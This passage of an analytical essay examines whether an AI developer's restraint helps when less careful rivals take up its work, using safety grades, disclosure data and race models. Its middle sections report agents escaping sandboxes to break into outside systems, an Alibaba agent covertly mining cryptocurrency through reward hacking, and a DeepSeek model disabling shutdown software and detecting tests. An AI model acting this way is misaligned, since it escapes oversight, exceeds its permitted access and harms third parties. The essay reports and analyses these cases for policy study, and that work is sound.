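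A twelvefold difference in a test would make *k* equal to 12 only if all the harm from a unit of AI activity came from the kind of misuse tested. Suppose such misuse accounts for 5 per cent of the harm American models do, and DeepSeek's model is as safe as theirs in every other respect. Then *k* is 0.95 + (0.05 × 12), or 1.55, barely past the break-even point. If such misuse accounts for 20 per cent, *k* is 3.2. The calculation also assumes that both models are equally useful to a criminal, but CAISI found DeepSeek's well behind at hacking.

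### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asks independent experts to grade AI companies on their safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers, one of them based in Beijing, assessed 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. They graded against an absolute standard, and no company averaged 3 or higher on a scale where 4 is an A.

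| Company | Country | Overall score | Grade for current harms | HELM Safety (best = 1) | AIR-Bench (best = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B− | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D− | not available | not available |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C− | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C− | 0.98 | 0.86 |
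| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D− | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The three leading American companies score far above the Chinese ones overall. Much of that difference comes from what the companies publish, such as safety policies and whistleblowing rules. The column for current harms is the closest to *k*, because it covers how models behave in tests and what has gone wrong in practice. The gap is smaller in that column, with Z.ai and Alibaba just behind OpenAI and Google and ahead of Meta and xAI. The reviewers failed xAI partly because its Grok model had mass-produced sexualised images of real people, including children.

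The last two columns show tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and avoid discrimination, among other things. Alibaba's model came first on one and Z.ai's on the other. Z.ai's good score doesn't necessarily conflict with CAISI's finding that a slightly later Z.ai model answered sensitive biology questions. A benchmark that mostly asks for bad things outright mainly tests whether a model recognises obvious requests. It is a much weaker test of how the model copes with a patient attacker or a task that runs for hours.

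Overall scores can't stand in for *k* either. Anthropic's score is more than five times DeepSeek's, but that doesn't mean DeepSeek does five times the harm. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, since it relies on what companies disclose. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer its questionnaire.

If Anthropic alone held back and its customers moved to OpenAI or Google, *k* would probably be close to 1. *k* might be higher if they moved to xAI than if they moved to Alibaba.

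### What Chinese companies publish and what Beijing requires

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted safety disclosures by nine leading Chinese developers. It found a safety result for only 31 of the 857 models they had released since 2021, and only nine of those results were available by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but SemiAnalysis gave no comparable percentage for American companies.

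Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the 3.6 per cent figure looks worse than it is because the researchers counted each size and version of a model separately and did not extend a result for the main model to its variants. A company that tested its main model and then released nine smaller versions would score 10 per cent. The firm also warned that a missing result does not prove that nobody ran a test, and DeepSeek says it does run them. The count is good evidence that outsiders can't check Chinese models, but only weak evidence that the models are more dangerous.

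Chinese officials are aware of the dangers. China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published on 14 September under the internet regulator's supervision, warns that models may take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive their testers and hide their capabilities. But according to SemiAnalysis, the framework imposes no duties that depend on how capable a model is.

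Beijing's binding rules mostly govern products and their effects on users. They require companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. The Future of Life Institute found no text watermark in Anthropic's products, and OpenAI had developed one without adopting it. So Chinese companies may well be more careful about harm from unlabelled fakes, and *k* could be below 1 for that harm. But labelling rules don't reduce the risk of a model helping someone attack a power station.

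### Agents that broke out

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to complete their task. METR, an American non-profit that studies what AI agents can do, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. A security executive said in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* that Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. Australia said in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly.

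These are failures by the two companies the Institute ranks highest. They involved real systems belonging to other people, so they come closer to what *k* measures than any benchmark does. Anyone who thinks American developers are the careful ones has to explain why an OpenAI test ended in an attack on a stranger's computers.

Part of the explanation may be that the American models are better at breaking in. A less capable agent with the same bad habits would have stayed in its sandbox, so these incidents don't show that OpenAI takes less care than DeepSeek. They do show that a more careful company can cause more harm if its models are more capable. The number of incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how many agents each company runs, since a company that runs many more will have more accidents at the same rate.

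Outsiders might not hear of a similar incident in China. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* points out that Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law doesn't guarantee publication either, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents anyway. Colville looked instead at Chinese labs' technical papers and found agents exploiting network access that their sandboxes already allowed, and sometimes crashing internal systems. None of the papers described an agent escaping a properly secured sandbox or harming anyone else's systems.

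The closest Chinese case is an experimental Alibaba agent called ROME. During training, and without being told to, it probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught it before the research team did, and the researchers described it in a paper. Colville traces incidents of this kind in both countries to reward hacking, in which an agent maximises its score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Alibaba's researchers have called reward hacking inevitable. If the cause is training methods that everybody uses, there is little reason to expect a large *k* for accidents.

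### Whether care lasts

A rival should be compared with the restraining actor as it would have been had it stayed in the market, where competition may have made it less careful. Suppose a rival does twice as much harm per contract as the careful company does today, but competition would lead the careful company to cut corners until it did 50 per cent more harm per contract. *k* then falls from 2 to 1.33. At a leakage rate of 0.67, withdrawing does some good, whereas it would have backfired if *k* had stayed at 2. Race models try to explain why competition makes companies less careful, and company policies since 2025 suggest that this has already begun.

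Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections the company must have in place as its models become more dangerous. The policy used to include a pledge to pause if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic gave the usual argument against restraint, that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

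OpenAI had added a narrower clause in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much its own precautions can achieve. It promises to confirm first that the release has happened, to announce any change publicly, to make the change only if it judges that the overall risk of severe harm won't meaningfully increase, and to remain more protective than the rival.

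The last promise stops OpenAI from becoming the less careful of the two, but it allows almost the whole gap to close. A company 1.1 times as careful as its rival would keep the promise, yet its *k* would be well below the 1.5 that the argument needs in the worked example. The promise also makes OpenAI's care depend on its rival's, so a careless release by a Chinese company could lead OpenAI to loosen its own safeguards.

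Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and said Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments to pause. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, told the institute that companies now plan to release systems even when they are demonstrably unsafe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had anything durable to replace it.

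In Anthropic's defence, a pledge that a company would break under pressure isn't worth much, and an honest conditional promise may be better than an unconditional one nobody believes. Anthropic also postponed a training run in November, so its care has not simply declined. But a company can't easily claim that it must stay in the race because it is the careful one, and then make its care conditional on the race. An estimate of *k* based on Anthropic's old policy is out of date.

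### Each side rates itself

If Chinese developers are twice as dangerous as American ones, American developers are half as dangerous as Chinese ones. So the two countries can't both be the more careful one if they count the same harms, though both tend to think they are.

When CAISI published its 2025 results on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The agency had a stake in its measurements, though that doesn't make them wrong. CAISI also counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and in a later test it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese. Those are fair complaints, but propaganda and censorship are different harms from cyberattacks, and combining them makes separate gaps look like one.

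In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned of behaviour in Chinese models that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Hidden behaviour is possible, and researchers find it hard to rule out. But anyone who relies on that possibility can dismiss any good result for a Chinese model, and an American model could have hidden behaviour too.

China's government also rejected its rival's account. After Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September, Beijing dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance, TechRadar reported. Amodei's proposal includes tighter limits on chips for China, so Beijing had reason to doubt that safety was its only purpose. Outsiders cannot infer from this suspicion how safe Chinese models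 are.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks that American anxiety about China rests more on perception than on measured gaps, because people mistake China's ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole industry. She is writing about capability, but the same habit could distort judgements of how careful each country is. DeepSeek's leaked database, which exposed more than a million records, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face are striking incidents, and each is convincing to people who already distrust the country involved.

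Companies also overrate themselves. DeepSeek's own tests put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the leading American ones. CAISI (2026) tested it on benchmarks chosen in advance and found a gap of about eight months. Care is much harder to measure than capability, so companies' reports of their own care deserve even less trust.

### Evidence an outsider could accept

Findings are most believable when they go against the publisher's interest. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their own break-ins do, and so does the Alibaba paper on ROME.

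In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published an unusually critical assessment of a DeepSeek model. According to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Fangcun ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public service and took no money or special access from the company. The model did better than earlier versions on blackmail and on access to dangerous tools, but when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. The rate fell to 2 per cent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. An American reader has little reason to suspect a Chinese group of exaggerating a Chinese model's faults. But the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

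Fangcun's figures still don't give a value for *k*, because they cover only one side. To get one, somebody would have to run the same evaluations on American models, each set up as its customers get it. CAISI's work with UK AISI is a step in that direction, since having a British partner makes it harder to choose only the results that suit Washington, and having a Chinese one would make it harder still.

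American companies don't yet meet the standard either. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which would help if the evaluators could publish their findings without the company's permission.

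Tests can't replace a record of what went wrong in use. Aviation regulators compare airlines by accidents per flight. The equivalent for AI agents would be unauthorised intrusions per million hours of work, with both countries using the same definition. Chinese companies already report serious incidents to their government, so the data may partly exist. The Chinese government would have to release it, and the US government would have to require the same reporting from American companies.

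How precise the evidence must be depends on the leakage rate. If rivals would take up only a tenth of the forgone activity, restraint would backfire only if the restraining actor were more than ten times as careful as they are, and even rough figures could rule that out. If rivals would take up nearly all of it, a small difference in care would be enough to make restraint backfire, and no published test is precise enough to detect one.

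## How rivals' safety effort depends on the race

Developers choose how careful to be, and the choice depends partly on how close their competitors are and how much they would mind losing to them. Comparing developers by their test results overlooks this by treating carefulness as a fixed trait. When one developer holds back, the others may change their behavior in response, which can determine whether the restraint does any good.

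### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two players' choices strategic complements when each wants to do more of something if the other does more, and strategic substitutes when each wants to do less in response. Safety effort can be either. If a company tests its products for longer and its rival then feels able to do the same, their efforts are complements. If the rival takes the company's caution as a reason to test less, they are substitutes.

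Under the accounting rule, the reaction term, *R*, is negative when countries' safety efforts are complements and positive when they are substitutes. In the earlier example of a ban on unsupervised AI agents, the country avoided ten incidents at home and foreign sellers caused 7.5 on the contracts they took over, so the total fell by 2.5. Suppose those sellers already had 2,000 contracts, which caused 30 incidents a year. If they became 10 per cent more careful on those contracts, they would cause three fewer incidents, *R* would be −0.3 and the total would fall by 5.5. If they became 10 per cent less careful, *R* would be 0.3 and the total would rise by 0.5.

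A change in the rivals' habits matters more when they already have more business. If they had 20,000 contracts and 300 incidents, a change of only 1 per cent would have the same effect. A small country should therefore think hard about how its restraint affects large rivals, although they are also less likely to notice it.

Competition for customers tends to make rivals' safety efforts reinforce each other. A company that spends another month on testing loses sales if its rival rushes a product out, but loses fewer if the rival is testing too. OpenAI's safety policy already works this way, since it may loosen after a rival's careless release. A shared danger can have the opposite effect. If one laboratory's precautions make a global accident less likely, another may decide that the world can tolerate a little more risk from its own work.

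Companies also learn from each other's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. The firm that releases first gets more of the market, but its release also shows everyone whether its system is safe, which gives a clue about the other firm's system. If private tests reveal more than a rival's release would, a firm is keener to release early when its rival does, for fear of missing out. If private tests are poor, the firm may prefer to wait and see what happens to its rival.

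A firm that holds back makes it easier for its rival to wait if tests are good. But if tests are poor, the rival loses the chance to learn from that firm's release and may experiment on the public itself. Choi and colleagues also found that firms are more likely to release too early when the first mover gains more and when the two systems are more alike.

### Racing to the Precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety each competitor would choose in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so once the race is won, the losing teams' safety levels don't affect the risk.

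A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Capability and safety are on the same scale, so complete safety requires giving up one unit of capability, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for a fifth of complete safety. If complete safety took two extra years of work, a lead of 0.2 would be about five months.

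Suppose that everybody knows everybody's capability. Call the gap between the leader and the runner-up Δ, and the leader's safety *s*. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Victory would then be worth *s* − Δ to it, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Defeat is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*. The runner-up therefore tries to win if

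*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

***s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e***

When all competitors know each other's capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the runner-up's safety is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. At *e* = 1, the runner-up takes no precautions. It still loses, so its recklessness never directly causes a disaster, but that recklessness forces the leader to hurry.

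At *e* = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. This is close to Amodei's proposal that American companies use their lead, and no more than that, to slow down for safety. At *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is twice its lead, because the runner-up also fears a disaster and takes some precautions. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the runner-up's is 0.2. Amodei's limit therefore assumes that China would give up nothing for safety.

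The formula also helps explain why Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much safety a lead allows. Suppose the lead is six months and *e* = 1. If complete safety takes two years, the leader can achieve a quarter of it, and the risk of disaster is 75 per cent. If it takes ten years, as someone closer to Lifland's view might say, the leader can achieve a twentieth, and the risk is 95 per cent. I would not take the percentages themselves seriously, because the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

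In this race, the leader would like to be more careful than competition allows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) goes further and describes conditions in which firms race towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do, even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. A company's decision to stay in a race is therefore weak evidence that the race is worthwhile.

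### Enmity and information

Lower enmity usually makes the race safer and never makes it more dangerous in any version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. Rivals could also share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose *e* is 1, the lead is 0.2, the winner gives away half the prize, and the teams regard a donation as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. The promise then reduces the effective enmity to 0.625, which raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.32 and lowers the risk from 80 to 68 per cent.

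Amodei wants to make the race safer by widening the lead, partly through tighter limits on chip sales to China. In the model, this works if enmity stays the same. But Xiang Ligang's complaint suggests that China may see the limits as hostile, and a country that expects its rival to exploit a victory will be more afraid of losing. If the limits widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.25 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.33, making the race more dangerous despite the wider lead.

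Suppose that no team in the model knows even its own capability, which could lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Each extra chance of winning is worth *se*, the difference between winning and letting an equally careful rival win. But the cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. These effects balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), capped at 1.

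If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks, and safety is *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1. The table applies the three formulas to two teams whose capabilities vary at random.

| Highest possible capability (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
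| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when no team knows where it stands, because a team that cuts corners may be giving up safety in a race it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by taking risks. Two teams that know they are nearly level each have a strong reason to cut corners, and when µ is high, near ties are more common than races between two weak teams. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams makes the race more dangerous, except sometimes when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

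### When one team leaves

We can also use the formula for the leader's safety to work out what happens if a team leaves the race. We assume that *e* is 1 and that every team knows every other team's capability. All the teams have the same preferences, so none is more careless by nature than another.

| Capabilities | Who leaves | Winner's lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 | nobody | 0.2 | 80% |
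| | the leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| | the runner-up | 0.7 | 30% |
| | the last team | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 | nobody | 0.4 | 60% |
| | the leader | 0.1 | 90% |
| | the runner-up | 0.5 | 50% |
| | the last team | 0.4 | 60% |

The leader's exit lowers the risk if the second team is further ahead of the third than the leader was of the second. When the three teams' capabilities are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, the exit ends a close race and leaves the next team far ahead, so the risk falls from 80 to 50 per cent. When they are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, the exit leaves two teams almost level, and the risk rises from 60 to 90 per cent.

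Only the leader's exit can raise the risk. If the runner-up leaves, the leader's nearest rival is further behind, so the leader can take more care over safety. If the last team leaves, nothing changes, because the leader's safety effort didn't depend on it. People usually argue against restraint on behalf of the leader, which is the only team for which the argument can be right in this model.

Under the accounting rule, *L* is 1 in both races because somebody always builds the AI, and *R* is zero because the losing teams' projects never do any harm. The effect of the leader's exit therefore depends entirely on *k*, which is about 0.63 (0.5/0.8) in the race where the exit helps and 1.5 (0.9/0.6) in the race where it backfires. Two rivals with identical values can be more or less dangerous than the team that left, depending only on who is close behind them.

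These two examples don't make the leader's exit look worse than it is on average. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every capability up to the maximum is equally likely, so with three teams the average gap between first and second equals the average gap between second and third. If µ and *e* are both 1, the average risk is 75 per cent whether the leader stays or leaves, but it falls to 50 per cent if the runner-up leaves. If any team leaves before anybody knows who is ahead, the risk falls from 67 to 50 per cent.

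If there are only two teams and one leaves, the other has nobody to race and takes every precaution. By this reasoning, if the United States withdrew completely, China might become quite careful, since its lead over the next country would probably be large. If only Anthropic withdrew, the remaining American companies might be closely matched and become less careful. But Chinese companies also compete with one another, and a team may be careless for reasons unrelated to a race. Someone who puts *e* at 1 would also regard even a safe Chinese victory as no better than a disaster.

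### Whether the leader or the laggard cuts corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the laggard can't build anything dangerous, because the highest score always wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), lets the laggard act. Two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology, such as a new weapon. Each has a level of knowledge from one to three, and in every period it may move up a level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state at level three has mastered the technology and runs no risk.

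In the model, each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −*e* if it loses the race, and 0 if it wins. The model assumes that *e* is below 1, so both states would rather lose than cause a disaster.

Suppose both states are at level two. The weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a 45 per cent chance of winning at once and a 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing. If both states wait until one has mastered the technology, each has an even chance of losing, so each has an expected cost of 0.5*e*. If one of them deploys the weaker version once and then waits, its expected cost is 0.05 + 0.25*e*, which is lower than 0.5*e* when *e* exceeds 0.2. If *e* is below 0.2 and the most powerful version is much riskier, both states wait and neither causes a disaster.

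Suppose one state is at level two and the other at level one. The laggard can deploy only a crude version that it barely understands, though it could do the same thing more safely if it reached level two. Stafford and colleagues find that it deploys at level one only if it greatly fears losing and its crude version works well. They expect that Britain would not take such risks to catch up with an American weapon, but that Russia might.

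An uneven race is more dangerous than a level one when the laggard fears losing and its crude AI works well, because catching up would make the laggard more careful. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the crude AI rarely works, the laggard waits while it is behind, and a level race is more dangerous because both states have something worth deploying. The leader may also take risks, deploying early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster that would hurt them both.

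A leader that slows down until its rival draws level could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous. Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins implies high enmity, which would make a frustrated China willing to gamble. But the laggard also needs a system that can win. Kimi K3 was far behind the strongest American models in the Chrome tests. If the same is true of more important capabilities, a Chinese company has little to gain by rushing to deploy a weaker model, and letting China catch up would be more dangerous than keeping the lead. This is a guess based on offensive cyber operations, which may be a poor guide to other fields.

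*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links unsafe choices to falling behind in a laboratory race, although the risk fell only on the person who took it.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. With *e* at 0.3, they varied the chance that a state causes a disaster when it deploys its most powerful version. Above about 20 per cent, neither state ever deploys that version before mastering the technology. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy it at every stage. Lowering the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make each deployment safer but increase the overall danger, because both states would stop holding back. At higher enmity this happens less often, because the states are already willing to use their most powerful versions. A country that holds back and gives its safety research to its rivals should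 therefore ask whether the research makes the technology safe, or only safe enough that rivals will deploy it while it is still dangerous.

These results depend on several assumptions, the most important being that a laggard can win without overtaking the leader. If only the best system brings rewards, a laggard has much less reason to gamble, and the race looks more like the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. Stafford and colleagues also assume that research advances at a fixed rate and costs nothing, so a laggard can't catch up by spending more. The model can have more than one equilibrium, and they report the least dangerous one, so two states that failed to coordinate could end up in a more dangerous one. The findings about gaps still hold when a disaster hurts only the state that caused it, and when there are more than two states.

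Stafford and colleagues advise against reading the findings as a reason for other countries to help the laggard catch up or help the leader pull further ahead. They would rather see governments reduce enmity or persuade both sides not to deploy.

### How much a small lead is worth

A team with a slightly higher score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*. In reality, a laboratory that is behind may have a good idea first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept the same trade-off between capability and safety for two states but made the outcome uncertain. The probability that a state wins is

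1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

A state's lead is now its capability minus its safety, less the same figure for its rival. The number *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if *m* is 5 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies the same kind of contest to two countries that can also choose a moratorium.

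More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. When *m* is close to zero, neither state takes any risk, since cutting corners barely improves its chance of winning. When *m* is very large, the leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. The large swings in the exit example occur in highly decisive races, because in an indecisive race every state is already close to complete safety and a leader's exit changes little.

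Trump's slogan combines the claim that losing would be terrible, which is about *e*, with the claim that a slight lead is enough to win, which is about *m*. Bauschard's doubts about the military value of a small lead are relevant to both. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that hype about rapid and certain progress can make a race more dangerous if states believe it, even when it is false.

They also changed what *Racing to the Precipice* implied about information. States that know nothing about their own or their rival's capability still take the fewest risks. But full knowledge of both capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In their example with high enmity, this happens once *m* exceeds about 6. Below that, full knowledge is safer, because a state that sees it is far behind may stop cutting corners, and evenly matched states gain little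 from cutting them.

A country that announces a pause also reveals something about its position. In a decisive race, rivals may learn that they are close and speed up. In an indecisive race, the announcement should do less harm. Secrecy could do more harm there, because a rival that overestimates the country's progress may rush to close a gap that doesn't exist.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. American officials thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets only four. By 1965 the United States had built more than a thousand. But the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they were in a close race and made them hurry. South Africa, by contrast,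 developed nuclear weapons in secret and did not provoke its rivals into a race.

These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. Building a thousand missiles is dangerous, but it isn't the same as skimping on the safety of each one, and a government that feared an attack might have built them anyway. The atomic bomb fits the theory better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their results. Once the Americans were confident the bomb would work, they put enormous resources into it. They tested it in 1945 even though Edward Teller had suggested it might ignite the atmosphere and some physicists were still uneasy.

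### When losers can also cause a disaster

In Armstrong's model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. This fits AI in 2026 poorly, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test before anyone had won the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk too. Each state then takes fewer precautions because, as with any public good, part of the benefit goes to its rival. At *e* = 1, when neither state knows its capability and both contribute equally to the danger, each takes half the precautions it would take if only the winner's mattered.

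Once losing projects can do damage, a country that leaves the race changes how carefully its rivals run projects they would have run anyway, so the reaction term *R* is no longer zero. Its sign depends on whether the country's exit eases the pressure on those rivals or leaves them level with each other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered states that differ in how much they fear a disaster. They suggest, by analogy with research on military casualties, that democracies fear it more than autocracies do. A democracy then takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting. The analogy is debatable, but racing any rival that is less careful by nature makes the careful side less careful too. So comparing how careful the two countries would be on their own overstates *k*, and with it the harm that the careful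 country would do by leaving the race.

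## What the number of competitors changes

When a company gives up a use of AI, the more rivals it has, the more of its work usually continues without it. But competition also affects how careful the company would have been if it had stayed.

### Sharing out a market

In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot described a market with a few firms, and economics textbooks still use his model. Each firm has the same cost per unit and chooses how much to sell, and the price falls in a straight line as total sales rise. Because selling more lowers the price of everything a firm sells, each firm limits its sales a little.

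Let *S* be the number of units that buyers would take if the price only just covered the cost. A firm earns most by selling half of what its rivals leave of *S*. With *n* equal firms, each therefore sells *S*/(*n* + 1). If one leaves, the other *n* − 1 firms each sell *S*/*n*, so together they sell an extra

(*n* − 1) × (*S*/*n* − *S*/(*n* + 1)) = (*n* − 1)*S* / (*n*(*n* + 1))

The departing firm used to sell *S*/(*n* + 1). Dividing the extra sales by that figure gives the leakage rate:

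***L* = 1 − 1/*n***

Suppose buyers would take 6,000 contracts for unsupervised AI agents if they were sold at cost. Five firms would sell 1,000 each. If one left, the other four would sell 1,200 each, replacing 800 of its 1,000 contracts. If the firm gave up only 100 contracts, its rivals would sell 80 more, which is the same share.

| Firms before the exit (*n*) | Leakage rate (*L*) | Restraint backfires if *k* is above |
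|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.11 |

If several firms leave together and *r* remain, those *r* firms replace *r*/(*r* + 1) of the lost sales, so *L* depends only on *r*. Suppose four of the five firms are in one country and its government bans the contracts. The fifth firm, which is foreign, expands from 1,000 contracts to 3,000, replacing half of the 4,000 lost. *L* is therefore 0.5 for the ban, compared with 0.8 if one company withdrew alone. A company that would achieve little by withdrawing may still have good reason to support a law that also binds its competitors.

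These figures depend on the strong assumptions that the firms sell the same product at the same cost and can expand without their costs rising. *L* is lower than in the table if the firms are short of chips, as Chinese labs are according to ChinaTalk, or if customers dislike the alternatives. A new firm may also enter when an old one leaves, which pushes *L* towards 1. The model also assumes that firms hold back output to keep the price up. If they compete on price instead, and at least two of the remaining firms can each serve every customer, they undercut each other until the price equals the cost, and *L* is 1 even with only three firms at the start.

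### When one release is enough

Counting contracts works poorly when the harm happens only once. If somebody publishes instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, a second copy from somebody else adds much less harm. The harm then depends mostly on whether anybody goes ahead.

Suppose five laboratories could each release a risky AI system, and each does so with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that none does is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the chance of at least one release is 67 per cent. If one laboratory promises never to release, the chance is still 59 per cent.

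| Actors | Chance that at least one deploys | Chance if one of them abstains | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 16 |
| 5 | 67% | 59% | 8 |
| 10 | 89% | 87% | 3 |

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed a version of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their version, everybody means well and wants the same outcome, but each judges separately whether an action would do good, and some mistakenly judge it too favourably. Since any one of them can carry out the action, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and the more people there are, the further wrong that person is likely to be. The philosophers argue that somebody in this position should consider that others could have acted and chose not to.

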